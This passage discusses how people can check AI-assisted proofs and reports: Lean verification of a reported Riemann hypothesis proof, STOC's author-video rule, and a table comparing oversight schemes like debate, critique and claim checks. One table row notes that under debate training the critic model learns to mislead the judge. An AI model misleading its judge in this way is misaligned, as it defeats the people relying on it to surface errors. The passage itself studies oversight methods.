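On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second would take 197 days without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks that did not require anyone to follow the argument or find it convincing. They describe this work in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

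People still have to check the statement of the theorem, the definitions it relies on and any extra axioms. For a famous problem, this is a short text that many experts can examine, and it is far less to read than the whole proof. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Suppose a file made this claim only about zeros with a real part greater than 1. The function has no such zeros, so the claim would be true and easy to prove, but it would not establish the Riemann hypothesis.

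Few reports can benefit from formal proof in the same way. In a council staffing review, someone could prove that a formula for surplus posts follows from its definitions, but not that the council's staff list is accurate. A proof also can't settle whether employees per 1,000 households is a sensible basis for deciding how many people a council needs. Formal proof works best when the whole question can be stated precisely, and most of the disagreement about a staffing review is over how to state it.

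### Asking the author to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has added a check on the author. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names.

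The video gives reviewers evidence about whether a person understands the argument. Someone who understands it is more likely to have noticed a gap in it, and a speaker who can't explain a key step gives reviewers a reason to check that step. But a speaker can rehearse a clear talk, or have a language model write it, and a fluent talk may be as persuasive as a fluent paper. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. An author can also understand an argument thoroughly and still be wrong. The rules are experimental, and no results yet show whether the videos help reviewers tell correct papers from incorrect ones.

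The table sets out what each scheme leaves to the reviewer and how a coherent but wrong document could still pass.

| Scheme | What the reviewer has to judge | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Whether its answers hold up | Better than people or the model alone in Bowman and colleagues, but no better than the model alone in Recchia and colleagues | Reviewers defer on subjects they don't know |
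| Online research | Whether outside sources support the answer | 73% to 74% accuracy in Recchia and colleagues, against 75% for accepting every answer | Finding no contradiction raises confidence even when the search was poor |
| Critique | Whether an objection is right | Fewer false positives in three of five pairings in Elasky and colleagues | The critic misses the error, or the judge doesn't check the objection |
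| Debate | Which side has the better case | Gains for people, mixed results for AI judges in Carro and colleagues | Neither side raises the decisive fact, or the judge can't check it |
| Debate training | The same, at every step of training | Higher and steadier accuracy in mathematics in Kenton and colleagues | The critic learns to mislead the judge |
| Random claim checks | Whether each sampled claim matches its source | By calculation, a 15% chance of finding one decisive error among 200 claims with 30 checks | Rare but serious errors |
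| Checks of claims that carry the conclusion | Which claims matter, and whether they match their sources | By calculation, certain to find the error if the list is complete and the checks are reliable | Unstated assumptions and omissions |
| Automatic tracing of numbers to files | Whether the files themselves are right | Flagged 49 of 49 inconsistent reports and none of 25 consistently wrong results in Dong | The same error throughout the record |
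| Rerunning code | Whether the data and method suit the question | Gave Dong the true results to compare reports with | A faulty method gives the same result again |
| Formal proof | Whether the statement and definitions say what they should | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Most reports have no precise statement to prove |
| Explanation by the author | Whether the author understands the work | No results yet from STOC 2027 | An author can explain a wrong argument well |
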